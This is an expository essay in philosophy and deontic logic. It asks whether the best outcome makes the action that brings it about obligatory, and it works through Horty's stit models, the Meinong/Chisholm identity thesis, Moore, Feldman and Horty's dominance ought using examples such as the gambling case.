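# Whether an outcome being best makes the action that brings it about obligatory

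## The question, and how choices and outcomes are modelled

Philosophers and logicians disagree about how the value of outcomes bears on what people ought to do. Much of the disagreement is about whether the fact that an outcome would be best implies that you ought to do what brings it about. People often make this inference, and its conclusion is often true, but that does not settle whether the conclusion follows. Work on this question comes partly from ethics and partly from deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and related notions.

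Suppose a woman is driving her father to see a specialist when he remembers that he left his scans at home. The best outcome is that he arrives on time with the scans, which requires her to turn round now. But if she turns round and the traffic is bad, they will be late, and he will lose the appointment and wait two months for another. If she drives on, the specialist will see him without the scans and do what she can. Although it is clear which outcome is best, it is not obvious that the woman ought to turn round.

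### Two readings of "ought"

The question is difficult partly because "ought" can be used in different ways. *Session 10*, Ruhr University Bochum's course notes on John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), uses the example "Albert ought to win the medal". A spectator might say this to mean that Albert deserves the medal, because he has trained so hard and people were already saying last year that he should have won. The spectator isn't telling Albert to do anything, and if he loses, the fault may lie with the judges. A coach might use the same words to get Albert out of bed, meaning that the team needs the medal, so he had better train and win it.

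The spectator judges that a state of affairs ought to obtain, without naming anyone who must act. This is an ought-to-be judgment, usually written O A, "it ought to be that A". The coach makes an ought-to-do judgment, that a particular agent ought to do something or see to something. Terminology varies. Bartha (2002), in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, contrasts evaluative statements with prescriptive ones, and the linguist Skibra (2022) speaks of "agentive" readings of "ought".

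An ought-to-be judgment evaluates a state of affairs, even when it mentions an agent, as in "It ought to be that Arthur visits his mother." The sentence "Arthur ought to visit his mother" is an ought-to-do judgment. Most deontic logicians after Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 papers launched the modern subject, treated ought-to-do judgments as ought-to-be judgments. According to Bartha, they did so because the two sentences about Arthur appeared equivalent and because logicians already had a clear account of when an ought-to-be sentence is true.

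### The inference in five steps

Spelled out, the passage from the best outcome to the duty looks like this:

1. Outcome X is the best outcome still possible.
2. So it ought to be that X.
3. X comes about only if the agent does K.
4. So it ought to be that the agent does K.
5. So the agent ought to do K.

In the car example, X is arriving on time with the scans and K is turning round. Steps 2 and 4 are ought-to-be judgments and step 5 is an ought-to-do judgment, so the argument switches from one kind to the other only at the end. Step 3 makes K necessary for X but leaves open whether K is sufficient. The woman cannot get the best morning without turning round, but she can turn round and still get the worst one.

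The main positions differ over where to stop:

- Defenders of the identity thesis, the claim that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be that the agent does it, reject none of the steps.
- Those who hold that duty follows the best available action accept the argument down to step 4 and reject step 5, because K may also lead somewhere bad (Horty's standard example is a bet).
- Those who separate judging outcomes from directing agents reject step 5 on the ground that a verdict on a state of affairs is not yet a directive to anyone.
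- Those who think the best may be optional, or even wrong, reject step 5 even where K is certain to produce X, since X may ask more of the agent than duty does, or may require wronging someone.
- Some logicians doubt the rule that leads from steps 2 and 3 to step 4, and stop before the agent's duty comes up at all.

The agent's ignorance, her own later choices and other people's choices complicate matters further, because they affect which outcomes count as "still possible" in step 1 and what K would actually lead to.

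### Ought as truth in all the best worlds

Steps 2 and 4 use the kind of ought that logicians usually study with standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes it as the most cited and most studied system in the field. Its semantics starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. From the standpoint of each world, at least one world is acceptable. O A is true at a world when A holds in every world that is acceptable from its standpoint.

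We can use a ranking of worlds to pick out the acceptable ones. Suppose we can compare any two worlds for goodness, the comparisons are consistent with one another, and some world is always at least as good as every other. Then the acceptable worlds are the best ones, and O A means that A is true in all the best worlds. O A does not imply A, because the actual world may not be among the best. This is the right result, since things often are not as they ought to be. O A also rules out O not-A, because there is at least one best world and A cannot be both true and false in it.

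On this reading, the step from 1 to 2 is close to a definition, because X ought to be the case if it holds in all the best worlds. The step to 4 needs the principle that whatever follows from something that ought to be also ought to be, which deontic logicians call inheritance. This principle is provable in standard deontic logic. If K follows logically from X, then "if X then K" is a theorem. By rule, every theorem ought to be the case, so it ought to be that if X then K. An axiom then distributes the ought over the conditional, so if it ought to be that X, it ought to be that K. In terms of worlds, all the best worlds are X-worlds and all X-worlds are K-worlds, so all the best worlds are K-worlds.

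Inheritance still has a bad reputation. In Ross's paradox (1941), a letter ought to be mailed. "The letter is mailed" entails "the letter is mailed or burned", so it ought to be that the letter is mailed or burned, and a person who burns it can apparently claim to have done one thing right. In Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958), Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. That Jones helps the robbed Smith entails that someone robbed Smith, so it ought to be that someone robbed Smith. Defenders of the rule have answers. Castañeda, for instance, argued that nobody who knows that John ought to mail the letter would assert only that he ought to mail or burn it, so the inference is sound and it is only odd to assert its conclusion.

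Neither paradox looks much like the woman's turning round, which is a means to the best outcome and is still up to her, so they give at most an indirect reason to stop before step 4. But the doubt matters later too, because Horty's own case against the identity thesis relies on inheritance, as Paul McNamara notes in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*. Anyone who wants to show that step 4 can be true while step 5 is false must first establish step 4.

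### Moments, histories and actions

Standard deontic logic does not represent time or choice. Horty added both in *Agency and obligation* (1996), and later in his book, by adopting Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's theory of action, which is based on Arthur Prior's logic of an open future.

The theory describes time as a tree whose nodes are moments. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* calls a moment "a temporary present". Each moment has a single past and several possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree, one whole way things could go, and it takes over the role that possible worlds have in standard deontic logic. Since several histories run through the same moment, a sentence about the open future is true or false only relative to both a moment and a history. For example, "Albert wins" can be true on one history through a moment and false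 on another. It is already settled that Albert wins only if the sentence is true on every history through that moment.

At each moment, the actions open to an agent divide the histories through that moment into groups, with each history in exactly one group. By acting, the agent confines the future to one of these groups, and chance or other people then determine which history in the group comes about. The woman in the car can choose the group in which she turns round, but she cannot choose the history in that group in which the roads are clear.

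The theory defines agency in terms of what an action guarantees. An agent sees to it that A, written [agent stit: A] ("stit" abbreviates "sees to it that"), when A holds in every history left open by the agent's action. Horty mostly uses this simple version. Oddly, it implies that everybody sees to it that two and two make four, since that holds in every history whatever anyone does. A stricter version, the deliberative stit, also requires that A was not settled beforehand.

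The guarantee requirement may be too demanding. McNamara imagines a man who fires at someone and hits him. There was no gust of wind, but if one could have knocked the bullet off course, no choice of the gunman's guaranteed the hit, so on this definition he did not see to it that his victim was hit. McNamara remarks that this "smacks of getting away with murder". The objection seems right about the ordinary notion of doing something, where a real chance of failure does not cancel responsibility for success. It matters less for the inference at issue, because "sees to it that" can serve as a technical term for what an agent has the power to ensure, provided nobody mistakes it for a full account of what an agent does.

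Finally, Horty gives each history a number for how good it is. O A is true at a moment if A holds in all the best histories running through that moment. (If there are infinitely many histories, there may be no best one, and the definition then needs more care.) A history keeps its number as time passes, but some histories stop being possible. The Ruhr University Bochum notes illustrate this with Anne, who ought to fly to see her aunt and, if she does not come, had better call. While the flight is still possible, the best history is the one in which she goes. Once she has stayed at home, that history no longer runs through the present moment, and the best of those that do is one in which she calls, so it now ought to be that she calls.

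It follows that something ought to be only if it is still possible, which is why step 1 refers to the best outcome still possible. Ordinary speech does not have this restriction. Although it is already settled that some children will die of starvation, McNamara is surely right that we still want to say this ought not to be. The restriction suits an argument that ends in advice to an agent, since it is useless to advise her to bring about an outcome that is no longer possible. But it comes from the model, and we should not assume that it applies to every use of "ought to be".

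Using a single scale of value is also a modelling choice. Bartha objects that giving each history one number, the same for everyone, leaves no room for conflict between one person's welfare and the welfare of all. He would let the ranking vary between agents and allow some histories to be incomparable. The five steps require only that there is a best outcome, so they still hold under these changes once we specify whose ranking we are using.

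### The medal as a model

Albert's situation, again from the Ruhr University Bochum notes, can be modelled with two actions and three histories that run through the present moment. He can give the contest his best effort or coast. In h1 he gives his best and wins, with value 8. In h2 he gives his best and performs well but loses, with value 5. In h3 he coasts and does poorly, with value 2. So the action of giving his best is the set {h1, h2}, and coasting is the set {h3}.

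"Albert sees to it that he wins", or [Albert stit: Albert wins], is false at h1. Albert gives his best and wins in that history, but his action also leaves h2 open, and in h2 he loses. The sentence is false at h2 for the same reason, and false at h3 because he loses there too. "Albert sees to it that he performs well" is true at h1 and h2, since he performs well in both of the histories his effort leaves open.

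The best history, h1, determines what ought to be. Albert wins in h1, so it ought to be that Albert wins. In h1 he does not see to it that he wins, so it is false that it ought to be that he sees to it that he wins. He does see to it that he performs well, so it ought to be that he sees to that. The spectator's remark is therefore true, and the coach's demand, taken literally, is false, because winning is not in Albert's power. The model separates the two readings of the medal sentence by applying a single ought to different sentences. A defender of the identity thesis can welcome that result, and the medal sentence by itself gives no reason to think that an ought-to-do is anything more than an ought-to-be about what an agent does.

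The model also makes the gap at step 3 precise. Winning is the set of histories {h1}, and giving his best is the set {h1, h2}. Giving his best is necessary for winning because he gives his best in every history in which he wins. It does not guarantee winning, because in h2 he gives his best and does not win.

For Albert, the five steps lead to "Albert ought to give his best", which few people would dispute. The morning drive has the same structure, with two actions, three histories, and a best history that belongs to the riskier action. There the steps lead to "she ought to turn round", which many people would dispute. The two cases differ in the middle of the ranking. The worst that can come of Albert's effort (5) is still better than coasting (2), whereas the worst that can come of turning round is worse than driving on. This difference does not affect any of the five steps, because after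 step 1 only the best history matters.

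## The view that agents ought to do what it would be best that they do

On this view, the woman in the car ought to turn round and Albert ought to give his best, because that is what each of them does in the best history still possible. The view combines the identity thesis, that an agent's duties are whatever it ought to be that the agent does, with a maximising premise, that what ought to be is whatever holds in the best outcomes. A person can accept one and reject the other, though the two are easy to confuse. Alexius Meinong, whose name logicians often attach to the identity thesis, did not think that duty always lies with the best.

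### From Meinong to Chisholm

Early modern writers usually applied the idea of obligation to actions. Leibniz, for instance, defined the obligatory as what it is necessary for a good person to do. To arrive at the identity thesis, someone had to apply "ought" to states of affairs and then derive agents' duties from what ought to be the case.

The Austrian philosopher Meinong (1853–1920) sorted actions into the meritorious, the correct, the excusable and the reprehensible, according to Hilpinen and McNamara (2012) in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*. It is better to perform a meritorious or correct action than to omit it, and better to omit an excusable or reprehensible one. Only correct actions are duties, and they differ from the other three kinds in that anyone who omits them deserves blame. So for Meinong a duty is always better than its omission, but an action can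 be better than its omission, and even better than some duty, without being a duty itself. Hilpinen and McNamara borrow an example from Sven Ove Hansson. If guests turn up unexpectedly, you may have a duty to offer them something to eat and drink, but you have no duty to serve a fine dinner, even though that would be better.

In the 1920s, Meinong's student Ernst Mally developed a formal logic of ought in which the letters stood for possible states of affairs, never for actions. He took "it ought to be that p" to express the will that p should obtain. The system failed because, as Karl Menger showed in 1939, its axioms imply that p ought to be exactly when p is the case, which makes "ought" redundant.

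The collapse takes only a few lines to derive. Mally's first axiom implies that if q ought to be, and if q then r, then r ought to be. His "if q then r" is false only when q is true and r is false. He also assumed that some state of affairs u ought to be, and that its opposite, not-u, is not something that ought to be. If p is true, then "if u then p" is true, so p ought to be because u ought to be. If p is false, then "if p then not-u" is true, so if p ought to be, not-u ought to be, which Mally had excluded. Therefore, p ought to be if and only if p is true.

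The inference from the best outcome to the duty relies on a related rule, inheritance, at step 4, and it avoids the collapse only because inheritance is stricter. K must hold in every history still possible in which X holds, as turning round does in the morning drive; a conditional that merely happens to be true is not enough. Medieval logicians doubted even the strict rule. Stephen Langton (1150–1228) pointed out that a man can visit his sick father only if his father is sick, yet a man who wills the visit does not will the sickness.

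The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the identity thesis the form that later writers discuss. In "The Ethics of Requirement" (1964) he defined "S ought to bring it about that p" as "it ought to be that S brings it about that p". In *Pojęcia wartościujące i deontyczne u A. Meinonga i R. Chisholma*, a comparison of the two men's value and deontic concepts, Juruś (1994) notes that the university in Graz gave Chisholm an honorary doctorate for his research on Meinong and Franz Brentano, and that he often based ideas of his own on this research. Horty called the thesis the "Meinong/Chisholm analysis" and, according to *Deontic 'cocktail' according to E. Mally's receipt*, traced it back to several German and Austrian philosophers.

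Chisholm's definition claims more than the identity thesis, because it makes judgments about states of affairs basic and derives agents' duties from them. The identity thesis could also be true if duties were basic and what ought to be, at least where agents are concerned, were just what would happen if everyone did their duty. *Personal and impersonal obligation* states the thesis as an "if and only if", reports that many philosophers have held it, and argues that it is false and that any similar reduction will run into the same problem. The five steps need only one direction of the thesis, from "it ought to be that the agent does K" to "the agent ought to do K". One convincing counterexample to that direction would therefore refute both the definition and the identity thesis.

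Bernard Williams offered the view some linguistic support. According to *'Ought', Ownership and Agentive Ought*, he held that even the "ought" used to state what people are required to do is an ordinary operator on whole propositions, and that adding an index for the person who ought makes no difference to the logic of the sentence. If so, there is only one "ought" for an obligation to involve, and it would be surprising if agents' duties did not reduce to it. John Broome disagrees, and thinks the index matters for reasons outside logic. Even if Williams is right, his argument concerns the grammar of "ought" and does not support the maximising premise.

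### Moore's maximising premise

The best-known statement of that premise comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In the preface to *Principia Ethica* (1903), he separated two questions, which things ought to exist for their own sakes and which actions people ought to perform, and complained that moral philosophers had nearly always confused them. He then defined a person's duty as the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. If this definition is correct, the step from the best outcome to the duty needs no argument, because anyone who denies it has misunderstood the word "duty".

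In *Ethics* (1912) Moore still held that an action is a duty exactly when it will have the best possible consequences, but he no longer thought that this is what "duty" means. If it were, he argued, it would be a tautology that people always have a duty to do what will have the best consequences, and it is not one. Bertrand Russell had objected to the definition soon after *Principia Ethica* came out, and commentators often credit him with changing Moore's mind. Moore had already used much the same objection in *Principia* against other people's definitions of "good".

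After this change, the premise could be false. A critic could describe someone who has no duty to do the best action available, as Meinong's scheme allows. This would be a possible counterexample, and Moore could no longer reply that the critic does not know what "duty" means.

Moore compared actions by what each will cause, as if every action had one total outcome. The view is hard to reject when each action open to an agent leaves exactly one history possible. Ranking the histories then also ranks the actions, and the best action is the one that leads to the best history. If it were settled that the roads are clear, turning round could lead only to the best morning, and few people would deny that the woman ought to turn round, unless doing so were too demanding or wronged somebody. In such cases, the identity thesis and the maximising premise together give the familiar consequentialist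 advice to take the action with the best results. Both still need to be tested on cases where an action leaves several histories open.

### Worlds the agent can get to

The maximising premise also needs a limit on which outcomes count. In a perfect world the father would be well and would need no specialist, but it doesn't follow that his daughter ought to take him home. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) argues more generally that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one, and so on our circumstances, not on what happens in a perfect world.

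Fred Feldman built a full theory on an idea of this kind in *Doing the Best We Can* (1986). On his account, an agent ought, at a given time, to see to it that p when p holds in all the best worlds accessible to that agent at that time. Roughly, a world is accessible to an agent when the agent can still act in some way that would make it actual.

Accessibility varies with the agent. Suppose the best morning of all is one in which the specialist decides to stay late. The specialist can bring that morning about and the woman cannot, so it may determine what the specialist ought to do but not what the woman ought to do. Accessibility also shrinks with time, much as fewer histories were possible for Anne once she had stayed at home.

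The theory ranks worlds by value, but it includes only accessible worlds, which are those the agent can get to. If p holds in all the best accessible worlds, then it holds in at least one world that the agent can get to. The theory therefore doesn't need a separate clause requiring that duties be within people's power.

How much this achieves depends on what it takes to "get to" a world. On a strict reading, the agent must have some action that would ensure that this world, and no other, comes about. The woman cannot ensure clear roads, so the morning on which she is back in time with the scans is excluded. So is almost every other world, and if chance always settles something about the future, she cannot ensure any complete world and there is nothing left to rank. On a looser reading, a world is accessible if some action of hers leaves it open. The accessible worlds are then the histories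 running through the present moment, and they include the best morning, although she may never reach it. The two readings coincide where every action has only one possible outcome, which is another reason why the view looks strongest there.

### The thesis in stit terms

Horty's formal statement of the identity thesis uses the looser reading. In his notation, an agent ought to see to it that A exactly when O[agent stit: A] is true. This means that in every best history through the moment, the action the agent takes guarantees A.

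The formula needs no special operator for duties. It uses the O that logicians already applied to states of affairs, and the rest comes from the theory of action. Keeping the two apart also lets us distinguish claims that a bare "ought to do" blurs. For example, fairness requires that a referee not see to it that the home side wins, or O not-[referee stit: the home side wins]. But O[referee stit: the home side does not win] would require her to cheat by making sure that they do not win.

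McNamara points out that the combination satisfies the laws of standard deontic logic. So an agent can never have both a duty to see to it that A and a duty to see to it that not-A. If both duties held, then in some best history a single action would leave open only histories in which A is both true and false. That is impossible, because there are no such histories and every action leaves at least one history open. Duties also combine, so if Albert ought to see to it that he trains, and ought to see to it that if he trains then he eats properly, then he ought to see to it that he eats properly.

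These laws include the rule that every logical truth ought to be, which under the identity thesis oddly gives everyone a duty to see to it that two and two make four. The deliberative stit would remove that duty, but then the rule would fail, and the agent's ought would no longer satisfy the standard laws. The empty duty seems the smaller problem, since nobody can violate it.

The formula also yields a nontrivial version of "ought implies can". *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes several principles that people defend under this slogan. A weak one requires only that what is obligatory be actually possible. An eclipse of the moon is possible in this sense, but nobody ought to bring one about. A stronger one requires that the agent be able to see to it. If ◇ means "in at least one history still possible", the weak principle leads from an agent's obligation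 that A to ◇A, and the strong one to ◇[agent stit: A].

Horty's ought-to-be satisfies only the weak principle. It ought to be that Albert wins, and he may win, but he cannot see to it that he does. For duties, the identity thesis delivers the strong principle, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that O[agent stit: A] is true at some moment.
2. Then [agent stit: A] is true in every best history through that moment, and there is at least one such history.
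3. In that history the agent takes some action, and the action guarantees A.
4. That action is open to the agent at the moment in question, so the agent is able to see to it that A.

It also follows that if an agent ought to see to it that A, then A ought to be the case, because A is true in every history in which someone sees to it that A. The converse fails, as in the example of Albert's medal.

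One operator and a theory of action yield a good deal, but the result about ability is not a defence of the disputed inference. The woman is able to turn round, even though she cannot guarantee the result for which turning round was recommended, and the principle does not require her to guarantee it. In Horty's gambling case, which he takes to refute the thesis, the agent is also able to act, since anyone with five dollars can place the bet.

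### Geach, Harman and who sees to what

An older objection, which does not involve chance, comes from the British philosopher Peter Geach. He complained that standard deontic logic does not distinguish the person who has a duty from the other people it concerns. *Geach's Deontic Quantifier* (Lokhorst 1999) reports his example, which goes back to an observation St Anselm made in the eleventh century. "John ought to beat up Tom" need not be equivalent to "Tom ought to be beaten up by John". But John beats up Tom in exactly the worlds in which Tom is beaten up by John, so if "ought" applies to states of affairs, the two sentences must be equivalent.

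McNamara discusses a less violent version. Suppose that Fred ought to dance with Ginger, perhaps because he has promised her a dance, while Ginger has no such obligation. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred. So it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger if and only if it ought to be that Ginger dances with Fred. By the identity thesis, Fred then ought to dance with Ginger if and only if she ought to dance with him. The thesis therefore appears to give Ginger a duty she does not have.

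Lokhorst thinks that standard deontic logic can accommodate Anselm's distinction once it has a device for turning sentences into predicates. One can then apply "ought to beat up Tom" to John, or "ought to be beaten up by John" to Tom, and the resulting formulas are not logically equivalent. They differ because in the first formula "John" stands for the actual John throughout, whereas "Tom" may stand for different people in different worlds, and in the second it is the other way round. If both names stand for the same person in every world, as many philosophers think ordinary names do, the formulas are true in exactly the same circumstances. So although the formulas are not logically equivalent, Lokhorst doesn't seem to capture whose duty it is.

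Horty's reply is more relevant. He distinguishes three sentences: "Fred and Ginger dance together", "Fred sees to it that they dance together", and "Ginger sees to it that they dance together". The first is symmetrical between Fred and Ginger. The identity thesis is about the other two, which are not equivalent to each other.

Even when it ought to be that something happens, it may be false that it ought to be that a particular agent sees to it. Suppose Fred and Ginger can each either lead the other onto the floor or wait, and they dance unless both wait. Suppose also that in the best history Fred leads and Ginger waits. Fred's action guarantees that they dance, whatever Ginger does. Ginger's action does not guarantee it, because Fred could wait too. So it ought to be that they dance, and it ought to be that Fred sees to it that they dance, but it is false that it ought to be that Ginger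 sees to it.

Horty thinks an objection by Gilbert Harman overlooks the same thing. In the 1970s Harman distinguished "ought" as a predicate of possible states of affairs from "ought" as a relation between an agent and a possible course of action. If there are two such uses, the spectator may be right that Albert ought to win even though Albert has no obligation to win. But once agency is explicit, the identity thesis does not imply that he has that obligation either, since in the medal model it is false that it ought to be that he sees to it that he wins. Harman may still be right that "ought" has two uses, but he needs a different kind of case to show that the duties of agents cannot be reduced to what ought to be.

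McNamara doubts that the reply to Geach works as it stands, because it takes two to dance. In Horty's model and the model above, either partner can force the other to dance, and neither can see to it that he or she does not dance. The problem is not limited to these models, because stit theory assumes that agents are independent. As Bentzen (2009) explains in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, this means that every choice open to one agent is compatible with every choice open to any other. If Ginger can refuse, then whatever Fred does, there is a history in which he does it and she refuses. No action of his guarantees that they dance, so he cannot see to it that they do. By the proof about ability, it cannot be that he ought to.

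A defender of the thesis can reply that Fred is obligated to do only what is up to him, such as asking Ginger to dance or being at the edge of the floor when the band starts. Geach's argument doesn't apply to these duties, because Fred's asking Ginger and Ginger's asking Fred are different events. But then Geach's original sentence, "Fred ought to dance with Ginger", is false, and so is "Fred ought to sell Ginger his car" if she is free not to buy it. The defender would have to explain away many such ordinary claims about obligation.

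McNamara asks whether Fred, even without irresistible charm, can't bring it about that they dance by asking Ginger. It seems that he can, if she says yes. A looser notion of agency that allows this would be another way to save Horty's diagnosis, since Fred, not Ginger, brought the dance about by asking. But it would mean giving up the clean definition of agency as a guarantee, which already had trouble with the gunman and the gust of wind. None of this counts against the identity thesis in particular, because the dominance ought that Horty replaces it with relies on the same guarantee.

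## The view that duty follows the best available action, not the best outcome

The identity thesis and the maximising premise look most plausible together when each action has only one possible outcome. Horty's main objection to the identity thesis, raised in 1996 and again in his 2001 book, concerns an action with two possible outcomes. He concludes that an agent's duties depend on how the available actions compare, so the agent may have no duty to take the action that could lead to the best outcome.

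### The gambling case

Call the agent Ruth. She has five dollars, which she can stake on the toss of a coin or keep. If she gambles and wins, she ends up with ten dollars, and if she gambles and loses, she ends up with nothing. Suppose that only the money matters, and ignore the probabilities. Three histories run through the present moment:

- h1: Ruth gambles and wins, with value 10.
- h2: Ruth gambles and loses, with value 0.
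- h3: Ruth keeps her money, with value 5.

Gambling is the set {h1, h2} and refraining is the set {h3}. The single best history is h1. Ruth gambles in both histories that her action in h1 leaves open, so in h1 she sees to it that she gambles. O[Ruth stit: Ruth gambles] is therefore true, and by the identity thesis Ruth ought to gamble. But she seems to have no such duty, since she does nothing wrong if she puts the five dollars back in her pocket.

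Horty answered Harman's objection by making agency explicit, since Albert cannot see to it that he wins the medal. That answer does not help with Ruth's case, because she can see to it that she gambles, even though she cannot see to it that she wins.

In his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha calls the example "completely convincing" and finds it "doubly strange" that the duty to gamble follows regardless of the probabilities. Even if Ruth had one chance in a million of winning, h1 would still be the best history. The size of the possible loss makes no difference either. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes give a version where losing has a value of −20 and refraining a value of 5, and the identity thesis still implies that the agent ought to gamble.

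The entailment also fails in the other direction. Suppose Ruth's aunt disapproves of gambling and will give her five dollars if she refrains, so that h3 is also worth 10. Ruth now clearly ought to refrain, because refraining guarantees her ten dollars and gambling does not. But she gambles in h1, which is still one of the best histories. So it is false that it ought to be that she refrains, and the identity thesis implies that she has no duty to refrain. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) includes a choice with these payoffs among Horty's later coin puzzles, and gives the same reason for refraining, which is that the agent gets as much as she would by betting correctly, without the risk of failure.

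Only the original case threatens the five steps, because they rely just on the entailment from ought-to-be to ought-to-do. The aunt's offer is a counterexample to the converse entailment, from ought-to-do to ought-to-be. If both cases succeed, weakening the identity thesis from an equivalence to a one-way entailment won't save it.

### The dominance ought

Horty's alternative uses the values of histories to compare actions, and then derives duties from the comparison. For an agent with finitely many actions, the definition has four parts:

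1. One set of histories is at least as good as another when every history in it has at least as high a value as every history in the other.
2. The choices of the other agents divide the histories into cases. Each case contains the histories in which the other agents make one particular combination of choices.
3. One action dominates another when, in every case, the histories it leaves open are at least as good as those the other leaves open, and the reverse does not hold.
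4. An action is undominated when no available action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A when every undominated action guarantees A.

Horty writes this dominance ought as ⊙[agent stit: A], to distinguish it from O[agent stit: A].

Ruth has no other agents to consider, so all the histories belong to one case. In the original gamble, gambling, {h1, h2}, may yield 10 or 0, while refraining, {h3}, yields 5. Neither action dominates the other, because gambling may turn out better or worse than refraining, so Ruth may do either. With her aunt's offer, refraining yields 10, which is at least as good as any result of gambling and better than the 0 she may get if she gambles. Refraining now dominates gambling, so she ought to refrain.

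Unlike the five steps, the dominance ought distinguishes Albert's case from that of the woman in the car. Even the worst possible result of Albert's best effort is better than the result of coasting, so giving his best dominates coasting, and he ought to do it. If the woman turns round, the outcome could be better or worse than if she drives on, so neither action dominates the other, and she has no duty either way. This is true even if the traffic depends entirely on other drivers' choices, since turning round is better if they leave the roads clear and worse if they don't.

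The fourth part of the definition needs more care when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose a prize grows without limit with the number you name. Whatever number you name, naming a higher one would dominate that action. No action is therefore undominated, and it would be trivially true that every undominated action guarantees whatever you like. Horty's general definition instead requires that, for each action that fails to guarantee A, some action dominates it and guarantees A, and every action at least as good as the dominating one also guarantees A. Under this definition, you ought to name a number above a thousand, but there is no particular number you ought to name.

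### Why the comparison needs cases

The division into cases is needed because comparing everything one action leaves open with everything the other leaves open would be too strict. The Bochum notes illustrate this with an exam. A student can study or slack, and someone in the course administration decides whether she gets a hard examiner or an easy one.

| | Hard examiner | Easy examiner |
|---|---|---|
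| The student studies | 4 | 9 |
| The student slacks | 1 | 6 |

Studying leaves open histories worth 4 and 9, and slacking leaves open histories worth 1 and 6. If we compare the sets as wholes, studying isn't at least as good as slacking, because 4 is less than 6. But the 4 comes from studying for the hard examiner, and the 6 comes from slacking for the easy one. The student does better by studying whichever examiner she gets, so studying dominates slacking when we compare the actions case by case, and she ought to study.

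The cases must not depend on what the agent does. Another student in the notes divides the possibilities into passing and failing. Slacking is better than studying both if she passes (6 against 4) and if she fails (2 against 0), so she concludes that she ought to slack. This is a mistake, because whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies. Horty excludes such reasoning by drawing the cases only from the choices that other agents make at the same moment. Stit theory already assumes that those choices are independent of the agent's own.

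This way of drawing the cases leaves out chance. Suppose Ruth has to pick one of two free tickets for the same coin toss. The first pays 11 dollars on heads and 1 on tails, and the second pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If another agent decides how the coin lands, there are two cases, and the first ticket dominates because it pays more in both. If chance decides, there is only one case, in which the first ticket may pay 1 and the second may pay 10. Neither ticket then dominates, so Ruth has no duty to take the first, which seems wrong because it pays a dollar more however the coin lands. Horty meant his restriction as a first approximation, and a natural repair is to let chance events also define cases when they are independent of the agent's choice.

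McNamara points out a related oddity in the first part of the definition, which implies that a set of histories is at least as good as itself only if they all have the same value. For example, {h1, h2} is not at least as good as itself, since h2 is worse than h1. He asks whether an action should fail to be as good as itself just because the future is open. The oddity is harmless on its own, because an action doesn't have to be as good as itself to be undominated. But it has the same source as the problem with the tickets. The definition compares the worst outcome an action may lead to with the best an alternative may lead to, even when those outcomes could never be alternatives to each other.

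### How the dominance ought is related to ought-to-be

The dominance ought keeps several attractive features of the identity thesis. McNamara notes that its logic contains standard deontic logic, so an agent's duties cannot conflict. Different agents' duties cannot conflict either. If Fred ought to see to it that A and Ginger ought to see to it that not-A, each has an action that guarantees the required result. By independence, the two actions share a history, in which A would have to be both true and false. The dominance ought also implies that agents can do what they ought to do, because if every undominated action guarantees A, some available action does.

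But this view gives up the identity thesis's implication that if an agent ought to see to it that A, then A ought to be the case. When Ruth's aunt makes her offer, Ruth ought to refrain, but it is false that it ought to be that she refrains. This sounds strange, but it follows from ranking histories by the money alone. Gambling successfully and refraining have equally good results, so the ranking does not favour a world in which she refrains. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* also separates claims about what ought to be the case for an agent from stronger claims about what the agent ought to see to, and it matches the stronger claims with Horty's dominance ought.

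Although neither ought entails the other, they never make opposite demands, provided that the agent has finitely many actions and there is a best history. More exactly, if O[agent stit: A] is true, then ⊙[agent stit: not-A] is false. To prove this, it is enough to show that some undominated action leaves a best history open:

1. Take a best history h, and let K be the action the agent takes in it. If K is undominated, K is the action we want.
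2. Otherwise some action dominates K, perhaps another action dominates that one, and so on. Dominance never runs in a circle, and there are only finitely many actions, so we eventually reach an undominated action L that also dominates K.
3. Now consider the case that contains h. By independence, L leaves at least one history open in that case.
4. Since L dominates K, every history that L leaves open in that case is at least as good as h, and so is itself a best history.

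Suppose that O[agent stit: A] is true. Then the agent sees to it that A in every best history, so the undominated action we found guarantees A. Every action leaves at least one history open, so this action cannot also guarantee not-A. So not every undominated action guarantees not-A, and the agent has no dominance duty to see to it that not-A.

The proof also shows that the agent always has an action that satisfies all her duties on both accounts. Ruth can satisfy them by gambling in the original case and by refraining after her aunt's offer. So followers of Horty have no reason to condemn Ruth for gambling in the original case. They disagree with defenders of the identity thesis only about whether refraining would be wrong.

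The two oughts coincide when the agent is alone and every action has exactly one possible outcome. There is then only one case, and one action dominates another exactly when its single history has the higher value, so the undominated actions are the ones that lead to the best histories. ⊙[agent stit: A] is true exactly when every undominated action guarantees A, and O[agent stit: A] is true exactly when the agent sees to it that A in every best history, so here the two are equivalent. In stit theory, an agent whose actions all have single outcomes is in effect alone anyway, because if another agent had a real choice, independence would put at least two histories in each of the first agent's actions.

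### The premise that the five steps lack

Suppose the argument from the best outcome to the duty has reached step 4, K is one of the available actions, and the agent does K in every best history. By the proof above, K is undominated, because some undominated action leaves a best history open and only K does. On Horty's account, whether she ought to do K therefore depends on whether any alternative is also undominated. She ought to do K, and the argument succeeds, exactly when K dominates every alternative.

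For an agent acting alone, this means that the worst possible outcome of K must be at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. If other agents are involved, the condition must hold within each case. Albert's best effort satisfies it, and Ruth's gamble does not. If K and every alternative have only one possible outcome each, the condition holds automatically, because K leads to the best history. People who infer the duty from the best outcome may be thinking of choices like this, or they may be leaving the extra premise unstated because it seems obvious.

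The condition depends on everything that K and its alternatives may lead to, so it can fail even when X is far better than any other outcome. If Ruth stood to win a million dollars, gambling would still not dominate refraining, but many people would say that she ought to gamble if the chance of winning were reasonable. So someone can agree with Horty that the five steps are invalid and still think that his condition for duty is too strict.

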